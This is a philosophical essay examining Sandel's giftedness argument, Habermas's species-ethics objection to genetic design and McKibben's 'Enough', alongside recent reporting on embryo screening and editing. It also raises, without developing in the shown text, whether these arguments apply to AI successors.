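# Sandel, Habermas and McKibben against engineered successors, and whether their arguments apply to AI

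## The enhancement debate and Sandel's argument from giftedness

Human enhancement means changing a person's body or mind beyond what healing or preventing disease requires. *Human Enhancement*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives corticosteroids that restore an allergic person's breathing as an example of therapy. A pill that sharpened a healthy student's memory would be enhancement. It is hard to say where changes to the person end and mere equipment begins in the series that *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* lists: laser eye surgery, contact lenses, glasses and software that enlarges text.

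Germline engineering changes the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the change passes to later generations. Many of its defenders favour what the philosopher Nicholas Agar calls liberal eugenics, in which parents choose their children's genetic traits and the state stays neutral between their choices. The libertarian Robert Nozick had already described this in 1974 as a "genetic supermarket". Bioconservatism is the opposing view that societies should restrain or forbid human enhancement even where it is safe and freely chosen. In *Human Enhancement Ethics*, Savulescu and Bostrom (2008) contrast it with transhumanism, whose adherents want people to be free to transform themselves quite radically.

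Three mostly secular arguments on the bioconservative side appeared within a few years of each other. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas published *The Future of Human Nature* in 2001 (in English in 2003), and the American environmental writer Bill McKibben published *Enough* in 2003. Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, presented his argument to the US President's Council on Bioethics in December 2002 (Sandel 2002, *What's Wrong with Enhancement*), then turned it into a magazine essay in 2004 and a short book in 2007. All three argue mainly against enhanced descendants, meaning later generations that descend from human beings but carry deliberate alterations. Their arguments need not count against AI successors, meaning artificial minds that take humanity's place whether or not any human beings remain.

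American companies now score IVF embryos for height, eye colour and IQ as well as disease, and they say they have helped to create dozens of babies, possibly hundreds, according to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026). *Want a tall, smart child?* (Polyakov, 2026) reports modelled gains of perhaps a few IQ points and one to three centimetres of height, and the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) advises clinics not to offer the service. Embryo editing is less developed. He Jiankui's experiment in China led to three edited children, and when a Columbia University team tried a more precise method on embryos not meant for pregnancy, most ended up with genomes that varied from cell to cell (Scientific American, *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*). The Columbia study's first author says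 in IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) that many safety questions need answers before any clinical use.

### The objections Sandel sets aside

Many people feel uneasy about designing children but struggle to say why. Sandel (2004) argues in *The Case Against Perfection* that the usual vocabulary of liberal societies does not adequately explain their unease. He supposes that each familiar worry has been resolved, then asks whether the unease remains.

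Sandel argues that concerns about safety and fairness do not fully explain people's unease about enhancement. Most people who hesitate over cloning would still hesitate if it were no riskier than ordinary conception. Some athletes have always had better genes than others, and nobody thinks this makes races unfair, so safe enhancements open to everyone would add no new unfairness. Height is a harder case, because each child who gains a few inches makes the others relatively shorter, and parents could end up in an arms race that leaves everyone worse off. A government could respond by subsidising the poor and taxing the buyers, but that would still leave open whether anyone should want a society in which parents feel they must pay a fortune to make healthy children slightly taller.

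Sandel's cleanest test case is MicroSort, a sperm-sorting service. Sperm that produce girls carry more DNA than sperm that produce boys, so a machine can separate the two before conception, and no one has to discard an embryo. The clinic sold the service only to families who already had more children of one sex and wanted the other, and most customers had chosen girls. Objections based on abortion, the sex ratio or discrimination against daughters therefore don't apply, and anyone who still thinks something is wrong with the service needs another reason.

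Sandel rejects the obvious objection to designing children, which is that it violates their autonomy. On this view, parents who select a gift for music steer the child toward a particular life and violate the child's right to an open future. Sandel gives two reasons for rejecting it. First, it wrongly implies that children would choose their own traits if their parents didn't, but nobody chooses their genes, and without design they are left to chance. Second, it can't explain why people also hesitate over adults who enhance themselves, since those adults don't take away anyone's future.

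Both reasons are weaker than they look. The first is true, since the child chose neither the random genome nor the designed one. But it shows that the child has lost nothing only if it makes no difference whether chance or another person did the choosing, and Habermas thinks it makes a great deal of difference. The second shows that autonomy cannot fully explain what is wrong with enhancement, but autonomy could still be the right explanation in the case of children. Steroids in baseball and genes for perfect pitch might be objectionable for different reasons, or only one might be objectionable. Sandel wants a single explanation that covers every case, but he never quite argues that there must be one.

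### The drive to mastery

Before stating his own objection, Sandel sets aside another popular one, that enhancement weakens human agency. If a hitter owes his home runs to a drug, our admiration shifts from the player to his pharmacist. Sandel sees some merit in this but thinks the deeper danger is that enhancement represents too much agency. He calls this hyperagency, the aspiration to remake nature, including human nature, to serve our purposes, and he calls the impulse behind it the "drive to mastery".

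This drive overlooks giftedness, which involves two claims. The first is that our talents and powers are not wholly our own doing, however hard we work at them. The second is that not everything in the world is open to whatever use we may want to make of it. Sport supports the first claim. Fans admired the baseball player Pete Rose for his grit, but they also admired Joe DiMaggio, who made the game look effortless, and nobody thinks a mediocre basketball player deserves a bigger contract than Michael Jordan for training harder. So excellence lies partly in displaying gifts the athlete did nothing to earn. The second claim is moral, and the first does not prove it, because the fact that my talents came to me by luck does not by itself show whether I may change them.

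Sandel argues mainly from parenthood. People choose friends and spouses at least partly for qualities they like, but they do not choose their children. For that reason, Sandel thinks, raising a child teaches what the theologian William F. May calls an "openness to the unbidden", a readiness to welcome what one did not ask for and could not have predicted. May also distinguishes accepting love, with which parents affirm the child as he or she is, from transforming love, with which they push, teach and correct the child for the child's own good. Parents need both, because those who only accept a child slide into neglect, while those who only try to transform a child badger and eventually reject him or her.

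In Sandel's view, parents who design their children let transforming love override accepting love. Their hubris would damage the relation between parent and child, and be a loss to the parents themselves, even if the child grew up free. Embryo selection fits this worry more closely than editing does. A couple who pick one embryo out of eight for its predicted IQ don't transform anyone. They choose their child for its qualities, much as people choose friends, which Sandel says parents do not do.

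Sandel's objection does not depend on a tyrannical state, so he rejects liberal eugenics too. He compares two American sperm banks. Robert Graham opened the Repository for Germinal Choice in 1980 to improve the human stock with the sperm of Nobel laureates. California Cryobank has no such mission and recruits the donors its customers want, ideally six feet tall with a college degree. Sandel argues that if Graham's scheme is troubling, the commercial one is too, because both turn children into products of deliberate design. The comparison will persuade only those who already object to Graham's aim. A liberal can answer that the problem with Graham was his talk of "retrograde humans", and that Cryobank does not use such language.

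### Humility, responsibility, solidarity

Sandel argues that even people without religious beliefs should care if the sense of giftedness fades, because it would bring three losses. The first is a loss of humility. Parents who cannot choose their child's traits learn to live with the unexpected, and he thinks this lesson carries over into life outside the family.

The second is a limit on responsibility. A coach can now blame a basketball player for missing a rebound because he stood in the wrong place, and may one day blame him for being too short. Parents would likewise be responsible for the traits they chose and those they failed to choose. Experts have since voiced similar fears, though these are not findings about families. James Tabery, a bioethicist at the University of Utah, told NPR that parents who had paid for a clever child might hold poor school results against the child. Polyakov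 describes the burden on parents, with couples trying to weigh one embryo's risk of schizophrenia against another's risk of breast cancer and second-guessing themselves for years.

Sandel argues most carefully for the third loss, solidarity, and he starts from insurance. His mechanism can be illustrated with invented figures. In a group of a hundred people, ten will each need $50,000 of medical care, but nobody knows which ten. Each person has a selfish reason to pay $5,000 into a common pool, and the ninety who stay healthy end up helping to pay for the ten who do not. If a perfect genetic test showed the ninety that they would never claim, they would leave, and the remaining ten would each face the full $50,000. A less than perfect test would empty the pool in stages. The people at lowest risk would leave first, the premium would rise for the rest, and the people at next-lowest risk would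 then find it a bad bargain and leave too.

Sandel acknowledges that the argument so far concerns self-interest, and that insurance only mimics solidarity. He thinks real solidarity has a similar basis. The successful owe something to the unlucky because their own talents were also a matter of luck. If people control their genes, he argues, they will come to see talent as an achievement. The rich will think they deserve everything they have, and those at the bottom will be seen as unfit and in need of repair.

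Sandel's analogy between insurance and social solidarity is weaker than it looks, because genetic testing gives people knowledge, whereas genetic engineering gives them control. A woman who learns from a test that she has excellent genes learns that she is lucky, which on Sandel's own account gives her a reason to share. His conclusion requires people who are responsible for their own talents, and germline engineering does not produce any. An engineered child's talents are no more her own doing than DiMaggio's were his, and her position resembles that of someone who inherits money. Sandel's best defence is that heirs do not reliably feel indebted to anyone, and that neighbours may be less generous towards a disadvantage they think the parents could have paid to avoid.

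### Is anything a gift if nobody gave it?

Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist, objects that a gift requires a giver and that nature has no likely giver. This would not damage a religious argument, but Sandel says that his reaches beyond religion. The fullest reply is in Hauskeller (2011). *Human Enhancement and the Giftedness of Life* asks what makes something a gift. A gift must be good, or at least seem good, to the recipient, who has not earned it and had no right to it. The recipient keeps it, but has a loose obligation to take care of it and to pass something on, often to somebody else, as people do when they give their own children what their parents gave them. Health and eyesight can meet all of these conditions without a giver. Atheists are grateful to be alive, and the feeling does not seem confused. Hauskeller holds that this diffuse gratitude comes before gratitude to a particular giver,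 since a person with no sense that good things can arrive unearned could not appreciate a present from a friend.

That seems enough to defend the attitude, but it gives less support to the prohibition on enhancement. Someone who alters a present may insult the friend who gave it, but if no one gave us our genes, altering them insults no one. Hauskeller concedes that we can't conclude we should leave our talents alone merely because we did not make them.

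Leon Kass, who shares Sandel's doubts about enhancement, objects that smallpox, malaria, cancer and Alzheimer's disease also come from nature, so the fact that something came to us unchosen cannot tell us whether to keep it, train it, medicate it or fight it. John Harris, a leading defender of enhancement, makes the same objection. Sandel answers that medicine honours nature because it lets a child's natural capacities flourish. His argument then depends on the distinction between therapy and enhancement, and his own example of growth hormone shows how weak that distinction is. One boy is very short because he lacks the hormone, another because his parents are short. They face the same teasing, and the same injections would help both. The magazine America complained that Sandel can say only that there appears to be some moral difference.

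Hauskeller gives a better answer by separating the given from the gifted. Malaria is given, but it is not good, so it was never a gift. This answers the objection, but if only good things count as gifts, we must first know which parts of the human condition are good, and we cannot work that out from the idea of a gift. Transhumanists and bioconservatives disagree, for example, about whether a lifespan of eighty years is a gift or merely a given.

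Nick Bostrom, the transhumanist philosopher, has imagined future music that is as much better than Mozart as Mozart is than bad Muzak. Hauskeller replies that if Mozart is good only until something better comes along, the same will be true of the new music, so there is no reason to trade one for the other. If Mozart is good absolutely, he argues, then people who see only room for improvement are missing something they already have. This is a fair criticism of a certain tone in transhumanist writing, but it does not apply to someone who loves Mozart and would like the new music as well.

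### Parents who already push

If it is admirable for parents to pay for piano lessons, tutors and tennis camp, why is it wrong to get the same results from safe genetic changes? Most critics of enhancement try to show that genes are special. Sandel instead agrees that engineering a child is similar in spirit to heavily managed, high-pressure child-rearing, and concludes that there is something wrong with the child-rearing. This is probably the cleverest move in the essay. He calls such child-rearing hyperparenting, and points to parents bent on raising champions and to the tripling of Ritalin prescriptions for the young in a decade. Two decades later, Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, brings the same charge against the screening companies, which press parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life.

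If the trouble with enhancement is an excess of transforming love, then it is a matter of degree and the technology is not wrong in itself, though Sandel does not dwell on this. Parents who chose one modest improvement and then loved whatever child arrived would have a better balance, in May's terms, than parents who left the genes alone and drilled their daughter at the violin for six hours a day. Kian Sadeghi, who runs the screening company Nucleus Genomics, told NPR that his customers want "a better version of themselves", not a superbaby. His claim is open to doubt, but Sandel's argument gives no way of saying in advance that such parents are wrong. Scholars disagree about whether Sandel meant to condemn every enhancement. Anton van Niekerk reads him that way, but Penrose (2016) argues in *Sandel on enhancement* that van Niekerk's critique fails.

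### Bad motives, and the reply in the 2007 book

The moral philosopher Frances Kamm made the most searching criticism. In *What Is and Is Not Wrong with Enhancement?*, Kamm (2006) examines whether a desire for mastery really drives enhancement and whether such a desire could make it impermissible. Kurtulmuş (2018) sets out her reasoning in *Looking for the Kernel of Truth in Sandel's The Case Against Perfection*. People may want mastery as a means to something else, such as a healthy child, in which case they plainly value things outside their own will. They may want it for its own sake but as one aim among several, and then they can still welcome good things they did not ask for. Even if they want nothing but mastery, it doesn't follow that enhancement is impermissible. If a scientist worked on a cure for congenital blindness purely because he wanted to dominate nature, we might not admire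 him, but he would be doing nothing impermissible, and nobody would ask him to stop.

Kamm's example of the scientist looks decisive against the 2004 essay, which locates the deepest moral objection in the disposition that enhancement "expresses and promotes". Sandel replies in the book that he never claimed that people who enhance must be acting from a desire for mastery, or that such a motive is a sin which no good result could outweigh. His subject is enhancement as a "habit of mind and way of being". Hauskeller takes him to be calling enhancement unwise rather than immoral, because a society that loses its sense of giftedness is worse off whatever its members' motives. On that reading, Kamm's scientist is irrelevant, but so, largely, is the question of what to forbid, since many things make a culture shallower and liberal states allow most of them.

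Sandel replies that two things are at stake. The first is a set of goods found in social practices: unconditional love in families, delight in natural talent, humility about privilege, and solidarity. His essay had already warned of losing these goods, which is a prediction about what people will come to feel. Kurtulmuş, following the philosopher Allen Buchanan, doubts this prediction because chance would survive even perfect genetic control. Genes do not fix how a child turns out, and two people with identical endowments can have very different luck. Hauskeller responds that what matters is whether people who trust in control will still notice the occasions for feeling lucky, not how many of them remain.

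The thin evidence from embryo selection supports Hauskeller a little. A few IQ points give parents very little control, yet advertisements in New York urge them to "have your best baby", and Tabery worries about an illusion of control. People could therefore lose their sense of giftedness without mastering anything. That makes the prediction more plausible but doesn't confirm it, and even if it came true, we would still have to weigh the loss against the diseases avoided. Kamm adds that enhancement might leave fewer people badly off and therefore in need of solidarity. Hauskeller answers, correctly, that solidarity is part of what makes life worth living, but that would be a strange reason to leave anyone worse off than necessary.

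The other stake is freedom, the book's main addition to the essay. The essay says that mastery would leave us with nothing to affirm outside our own will. In the book, as Kurtulmuş quotes it, Sandel also argues that changing our nature is a deep form of disempowerment, because we would be "changing ourselves to fit the world, rather than the other way around". A student who takes stimulants to cope with an absurd workload, for example, adapts to it and becomes less likely to complain. Unlike the appeal to gifts, this argument doesn't depend on a view about nature or gratitude. It also explains why enhancement can look like obedience even when the people who use it say they chose it.

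Kurtulmuş thinks the point concerns personhood more than freedom. Being a particular person means having some commitments and traits that one would not give up whenever a trade looked advantageous, so someone open to every possible enhancement would hardly be a particular person. This is perhaps the most defensible form of Sandel's unease, but it applies to adults who alter themselves. An embryo has no commitments or settled self to lose, so the argument applies least to designed children, Sandel's main concern.

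## Habermas on being designed by another person

Jürgen Habermas begins with the designed child, the person to whom Sandel's argument about freedom applies least. In *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas (2003) asks how it would affect a person to learn that somebody else had chosen some of her genes.

In an invented case, Clara's parents love music, and before her birth they pay a clinic to edit the embryo for exceptional musical talent. The edit works, and they tell her about it when she is fifteen. Clara wants to be a vet. She is healthy, her parents are kind, and nobody forces her to play, but Habermas thinks something may still have gone wrong.

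### Why genetic design calls for a species ethics

Habermas distinguishes moral questions from ethical ones. Moral questions concern how to live together justly, and he expects people to be able to settle them with reasons that everyone could accept (p. 38). Ethical questions concern who a person or a community wants to be, and he expects reasonable people to answer them differently. For example, a country that has got rid of a criminal regime may put the regime's officials on trial or try to forget them, depending on its history and on how its people see themselves (p. 39). Citizens of a liberal state have many ideas of the good life, so he thinks philosophers should normally leave ethical questions to the people who must live with the answers. Under that rule, philosophers would not normally judge parents who want a musical daughter.

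He makes an exception for genetic design. He argues that people can treat each other as responsible equals only if they already see themselves as beings who lead their own lives and come into the world on the same footing (pp. 40–42). Religions and cultures describe this self-image differently but, in his view, share a core of it. Part of it seemed too obvious to mention, that no human being had decided what another's genes would be. If parents begin to decide, the self-image might change so much that equal respect would no longer make sense to people. Habermas calls reflection on this self-image "species ethics". He thinks philosophers cannot stay neutral about the self-image, because the morality of equal respect rests on it. He mentions other threats to it, including intelligent robots (p. 41), but develops only the argument about genetic design.

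Habermas can make this argument without two more familiar objections. He does not claim that an embryo already has a person's rights, a view on which citizens of different beliefs have never agreed (pp. 31–32, 42), or that the genome is sacred (p. 87).

### The grown and the made

In everyday life, people distinguish what has grown from what someone has made. An engineer imposes a plan on dead material, while a farmer, doctor or breeder must respect the way a living thing develops or they will fail (p. 45). Habermas argues that parents who choose a talent for their future child take something like the engineer's attitude to the embryo, but the embryo will become a person who may find out what they did (p. 51).

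To explain what the discovery could do to Clara, Habermas borrows the German philosopher Helmuth Plessner's distinction between being a body and having one (p. 50). When Clara runs for a bus, she is her body. When she looks at an X-ray of her hand, she has a body, much as she has a coat. Habermas suspects that once she knows about the edit, she may more often see herself the way she sees the X-ray. Her quick fingers, which she had taken as part of herself, may start to look like equipment her parents ordered. The change "would take place in the mind" (p. 53), so it does not depend on how much the edit achieved.

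He then asks whether a sense of freedom requires an origin that no other person controlled. He draws on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who used "natality" for the fact that every birth brings a newcomer who can begin something unforeseen. People can act, which for Arendt means starting something new, because they were once a new start themselves (pp. 58–59). Habermas adds that to tell what she is from what others have made of her, a person needs something in herself that is older than her upbringing. Her body can supply it, as long as it comes from nature (pp. 59–60). On this view Clara's body cannot, because her parents shaped it as well as her upbringing. The argument describes a fear vividly but proves little, and Habermas admits that Arendt's idea does not entail that a designed child would stop feeling like herself (p. 60).

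### Authorship and symmetry

Habermas makes two claims that are easily confused. One, about authorship, is that Clara may no longer see herself as the "undivided author" of her life (p. 63). If she had loved the cello, this problem would not arise, because she would have made her parents' wish her own, as children often do when a trade runs in the family (p. 61). It arises because she does not share the wish, and no parent can be sure beforehand that a child will.

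Parents who raise a child to be a musician without editing her genes run the same risk, and defenders of liberal eugenics conclude that editing is no worse than lessons (p. 49). Habermas replies that upbringing works through communication with a child who will eventually be able to answer. As an adult, she can reexamine her upbringing, reject what her parents taught her and to some extent free herself from it. He thinks that psychoanalysis can resolve even neuroses in this way. He calls the genetic programme, by contrast, a "mute and, in a sense, unanswerable fact" (p. 62). Clara can object to the edit and refuse to play the cello, but she can't undo the edit by arguing with her parents.

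The contrast is weaker than it first looks. A future soloist has to start at an age when parents can only drill her, and by the time she can object, her childhood has gone (p. 83). Habermas replies in his postscript that irreversible drilling deserves the same criticism as editing, so neither excuses the other (p. 84). Sandel argues the same way against hyperparenting, but this reply weakens Habermas's position more. He now has to distinguish influences that a child can later shake off from those she can't, rather than genes from upbringing. An ordinary childhood contains plenty that she can't shake off, such as the mother tongue that Clara didn't choose either.

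The claim about symmetry concerns Clara's relation to her parents, and it would hold even if she loved the cello. Habermas argues that equal respect presupposes that nobody depends irreversibly on another person (p. 63). Many relations are unequal, but a servant could in principle have been the master, and children outgrow their dependence on their parents. Clara can never change places with the people who designed her (p. 65). Habermas distinguishes this from ordinary parenthood, which children can't reverse either, because begetting determines only that a child exists, whereas design determines something about what she is like (p. 64). He doesn't think a democratic vote could restore the symmetry, because a law that prescribed children's traits would invade private life, and a law that let parents choose would leave them responsible for the choice (pp. 65–66).

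It is less clear why a one-way act should make two people unequal afterwards. Clara's parents did something to her that she cannot do to them, but the edit gives them no continuing authority over her. She can vote, sue them and move to another city.

### The test of presumed consent

Habermas accepts some edits. Suppose the clinic had instead corrected a mutation that would have killed Clara in childhood. A doctor who does this treats the embryo as the person it will become, and may assume that she would agree (pp. 43, 52). Habermas allows this assumption only for avoiding extreme evils that practically everyone would reject (p. 43), so nobody can assume that a child will want to be a musician.

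Habermas's objection depends more on this test than on the claim about symmetry. Clara could not change places with a doctor who cured her any more than with a designer who enhanced her, so asymmetry alone cannot make design wrong. Its wrongness must depend on the missing consent. The boundary is also less strict than talk of extreme evils suggests, since Habermas counts a stronger immune system and a longer life among the aims that fit a doctor's attitude (p. 51).

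The test is harder to apply to embryo screening. If doctors treat an embryo, the person it becomes can later confirm that she agrees, but a rejected embryo never becomes anyone who could (pp. 68–69). Habermas admits that he is not sure whether parents who screen out a severe disease are taking a healer's attitude (p. 69).

### The objections in the postscript

In the autumn of 2001, Habermas presented his argument at a New York University colloquium led by the philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Thomas Nagel, and he answered the objections in a postscript. Nagel and Thomas McCarthy asked why it should matter to Clara's moral standing whether her genes came from nature and her parents' choice of each other, or from a designer's preferences (p. 80). People become moral equals by holding each other responsible and respecting each other, and an edited genome doesn't stop anyone from doing that. The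 German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher pointed to test-tube babies who have grown up, and argued that people need not find it harder to accept edited children as equals (p. 81).

Habermas agrees that other people might treat Clara well. For him, the harm is that she devalues herself. She feels she shares authorship of her life with someone else, and so finds it hard to take sole responsibility for it (pp. 81–82). He adds that a designer, unlike chance, owes her an explanation. Clara can ask her parents why they chose musical talent when another gift would have been far more useful to her (pp. 82–83).

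That difference is real, and it is the best answer to Sandel's point that children never choose their own genes, because nobody can be asked to justify genes that came by chance. But it shows that Clara's parents have taken on a responsibility, not that she has lost any of hers. Whether she would feel that she had is a psychological question, and Habermas himself wonders why people should not get used to the idea and say "so what?" (p. 54).

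Birnbacher also doubted that anyone would look back and refuse a general good such as a better memory (p. 85). Clara may resent a talent for music because it points towards one career, but a good memory would help a vet as much as a cellist. Habermas grants that the danger shrinks as traits become more general, but denies that it disappears, because parents cannot foresee how a gift will turn out in a particular life. Being unable to forget can be a curse, and a very clever child may become ceaselessly ambitious or attract envy (pp. 85–86). Even a mild physical handicap may turn out to be an advantage (p. 86).

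Habermas may be right that parents cannot know that an excellent memory will benefit their child, but then they cannot know that an ordinary one will either, and the same doubts apply to the stronger immune system he was willing to allow. A better reply to Birnbacher is Habermas's remark that the person who stands to benefit from an irrevocable decision must keep the ability to say no (p. 90). This puts the burden of proof on the parents, but it hardly answers Birnbacher's point that almost everyone would say yes.

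Dworkin varied four assumptions of the thought experiment: someone other than Clara makes the change, she finds out about it, she remains the same person, and she refuses to accept it as part of herself (p. 86). Habermas withdraws the objection if Clara chose the edit as an adult or could painlessly reverse it, and compares the case to cosmetic surgery (p. 86). If her parents never told her, no conflict could arise, but he says that they would have added deception to the programming (p. 87). That explains why the secrecy is wrong, but it doesn't identify any harm that the edit itself does to Clara if she never learns of it, and Habermas declines to look for one in her unconscious.

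Habermas has more trouble with the condition about identity. Parents can already select a child's sex, and Dworkin's argument can use this as an example. A girl cannot sensibly complain that she would rather have been a boy, because the boy would have been somebody else (p. 88). If parents may choose something so fundamental, it seems odd to forbid them to choose a talent for music. Habermas replies that choosing a child's sex looks harmless only because there is no moral reason to prefer either one. Outsiders could still object to a designer who fixed a person's whole identity, as if creating a Golem, even though that person could not object herself (p. 89).

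The same problem arises when parents choose between embryos without altering any. If Clara's parents had picked her from eight embryos for her musical promise, she could not say that they had changed her, because she would not have existed if they had picked another. Embryo selection therefore fits Habermas's worry about authorship less well than Sandel's objection, though Clara would still have to live with knowing what her parents had hoped for.

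In Dworkin's remaining variation, Clara is delighted with her talent. Under the test of presumed consent, her delight does not justify the edit, because her parents needed grounds for expecting her agreement before they acted (pp. 90–91).

### Does the argument rest on genetic determinism?

Habermas's talk of "programming" a person invites the charge that he thinks genes determine how a life goes. In *Habermas, Human Agency, and Human Genetic Enhancement*, Herissone-Kelly considers the crudest version of the authorship claim, that the designer writes Clara's life story and so prevents her from writing it herself. That version does depend on determinism, because a talent for music would not even make Clara practise, let alone determine the rest of her life. Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, discusses several recent critics who bring the same charge. Among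 them, Sruthi Rothenfluch cites genetic studies on how genes and surroundings interact, and Nicolae Morar cites psychological studies that do not support the idea that genetic modification would affect people's development. That evidence can only be indirect, because no one with an edited genome has yet grown up.

Habermas explicitly rejected determinism (p. 53). On what Wienmeister calls the ethical reading, he is asking whether people want to live in a world where parents choose their children's genes and the children know it. She argues that his critics mistake this question for a prediction about the effects of a technology. Leon-Philip Schäfer points out that a world with gene editing would be different even for a child who was not edited, because he could ask his parents why.

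This reading fits what Habermas says about species ethics, and no finding in genetics could refute it. But Wienmeister recognises that it creates problems for Habermas. If it does not matter how far genes shape character, it is hard to see why Habermas insists that editing is irreversible and upbringing is not. And if a community decided that genetic enhancement belonged to a good life, and could expect its future children to agree, Habermas would have no compelling argument against it.

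In his 2007 book, Sandel rejects Habermas's claim about autonomy but welcomes his idea that people need an origin beyond human control. Herissone-Kelly reports that Sandel likens this idea to his own idea of giftedness, and thinks it commits Habermas to more than the liberal neutrality he wanted to keep. Herissone-Kelly objects that the two points belong together. He thinks people can take responsibility for abilities they find in themselves, but not for an ability they have ordered, which will seem alien to the self that ordered it. He thinks a philosopher who paid for extra intelligence, for example, would feel that the resulting work was not really his.

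He sees that this gives Clara little to complain about, because she has had her ear for music as long as she has had a self. Her parents are responsible for giving it to her, but she can still take responsibility for having it. So the argument works best against adults who enhance themselves, the case where Habermas had withdrawn his objection.

### Less than a moral argument

Habermas acknowledges the limits of his case against genetic design. A person who breaks a promise breaks a rule of a practice she shares with others. Genetic design might change the practice itself, by changing whether people can take part in it as responsible equals, and he thinks nobody can condemn that by appealing to the existing rules (p. 92). He is left with considerations of species ethics, which lack the compelling force of strong moral reasons (p. 92) and about which he expects people to go on disagreeing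 (p. 93). He relies most on the claim that some pictures of humanity fit better than others with our seeing ourselves as morally responsible (p. 93). He argues that life in a moral vacuum would not be worth living, so we have reason to prefer a picture that protects morality, and therefore to hold back from designing people, but he says that this "is not itself a moral argument" (p. 94).

Habermas expected any damage to come from habit. Hardly anyone openly rejects equal respect, but people could lose the basis for it as they grew numbly accustomed to new practices (pp. 94–95). That is a reason for caution, but its strength depends on how likely the loss is. It does not look very likely in his own scenario, where Clara, the unhappy child, resents what her parents did, demands that they justify it and intends to live as she chooses. Someone who had stopped seeing herself as a responsible person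 and her parents' equal would be unlikely to do any of that.

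## McKibben on meaning, choice and knowing when to stop

Clara can at least object to what her parents did, but Bill McKibben worries about engineering that would also shape the objection itself. In *Enough*, he imagines a sixteen-year-old girl who feels happy without knowing why. She may be falling in love, or the artificial chromosome her parents bought may be making her body produce more serotonin. If they also paid for a cleverer brain, she cannot be sure that even her doubts are her own.

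McKibben had made his name with *The End of Nature* (1989), one of the first popular books on climate change. In *Enough* he writes mostly about genes, but he treats germline engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building machines molecule by molecule) as one threat, because he thinks any of them could carry humanity past a point of no return. His argument therefore included thinking machines from the start.

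### Installed ability and installed motives

McKibben's book opens during a marathon. He says that if his parents had altered his body to make him faster, they would have taken away the meaning he finds in running (p. 48). He says the same of a girl whose mother buys her both the skill and the inclination to play the piano, and of a minister's son with engineered piety, who would be "for all intents and purposes, a robot" (p. 48). This is close to the view Sandel set aside, that enhancement takes the achievement away from the person.

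McKibben's running example combines two different edits, one to the body and one to the will. Faster legs would not spare him the bad miles, because he would just reach them sooner. The libertarian writer Ronald Bailey, reviewing the book in Reason's *Enough Already*, similarly argues that ropes and pitons do not spoil a rock climb, and that a climber with better genes would still find rock that was hard for her to climb. Only an edit to the runner's will would remove the struggle, and McKibben (2003) describes such edits in *Design-a-kid*. People designed for athletics would not question themselves at mile 23, and people designed for piety might barely feel temptation. He thinks that being pulled in several directions is what makes us conscious and human. His argument is therefore much stronger against engineered motives than against a better heart or perfect pitch, which a child can ignore.

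*Me and My Double Helixes* (Talbott, 2003) shares McKibben's alarm but calls his reasoning self-defeating. Talbott argues that if an altered gene makes the minister's son a robot, an unaltered one makes the boy next door a robot too, since neither can rebel against his proteins. McKibben urges people to choose freely while describing them as creatures whose DNA determines their choices. The comparison with upbringing that troubled Habermas applies here too, since nobody thinks a child's running is meaningless just because her parents fed and encouraged her well.

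McKibben and Bailey debated this point in *Random Genes vs. Designer Kids*. McKibben's best evidence comes from Prozac, which he calls a blessing. Many people who took it still asked "Is this me, or is it the drug?", and some take regular breaks from it. An engineered child could never take a break. This reply doesn't depend on genetic determinism, because nobody thinks people on Prozac are robots. But Prozac users could remember how they felt before the drug, and an engineered child has no earlier self for comparison. Bailey asks whether a person with naturally low serotonin chose to be depressed. The engineered child differs from that person only in knowing that somebody picked her mood, so McKibben's argument comes down to Habermas's worry about design by another person.

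### Why he calls the technologies "anti-choice"

McKibben calls these "the most anti-choice technologies anyone's ever thought of", and he expects parents to lose their freedom first, because they would have to keep up with their neighbours in the kind of arms race Sandel described over height. He adds that the enhancements they buy would go out of date. In his *Wired* review, which Seton Hill University (2003) excerpted, David Gelernter wrote that parents who buy 25 extra IQ points can expect a 50-point boost to be on sale by the time their child has children. In The Intercept's *Bill McKibben on How Climate Crises and New Technologies Will Change...* (2019), McKibben said that the first child becomes "the iPhone 6: obsolete" when a sibling born five years later gets the newer version.

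People replace a phone because they value it only for what it does, and most parents do not love their children that way. The worry that upgrades will make people obsolete is more believable outside the family, since universities and employers do rank people by performance. It also depends on the size of each upgrade, and the few IQ points that embryo screening may now offer would not make anyone obsolete.

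McKibben says the engineered child has no choice at all about the traits her parents gave her. Bailey answers, much as Sandel did, that nobody chooses their genes. He would allow any trait that a reasonable person would accept, including 20 more IQ points, which is a looser test than Habermas's presumed consent. McKibben replies that parents will not keep to traits that widen a child's choices. He cites Gregory Stock, a leading advocate of germline engineering, who expects some devout parents to want an even more devout child. Bailey's test would seem to rule that edit out, but he also says no government agency should ever control the technology, so it is hard to see who would stop the parents.

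McKibben's further claim that one generation would bind all later ones is weaker. A granddaughter who disliked an edit might use the same technology to remove it from her own embryos. He thinks she would not want to, because people designed for speed will choose more speed for their children, leaving "no way, and no reason, to turn back". His argument requires more genetic control over motives than Talbott and Bailey think possible.

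He also fears that inequality will become hereditary. The Princeton biologist Lee Silver had predicted a division between the "GenRich" and the "naturals", and McKibben doubts that political equality could survive it. Bailey replies that people have never been equal in strength or intelligence, and that democracy rests on people being responsible agents who can tell right from wrong. Bailey is right about the principle, but an elite that outperformed everyone else from birth might be more likely to ignore it. He also notices that McKibben fears both that only the rich will get enhancements and that everyone will. Both could happen if the rich always had the newest version and everyone else had an older one. Whether that produced castes would again depend on how much each version added.

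### How much is enough

McKibben argues that beyond a certain threshold, more technological power no longer improves life and starts to remove the limits that give it meaning. He does not oppose technology in general. According to The Nation's *Germline Warfare*, he would keep antibiotics and computers, and he thinks existing technology and steady medical progress can feed the hungry and cure the sick without a posthuman future. Enter Stage Right (2003) quotes him as saying that "we live, most of us in the West, long enough".

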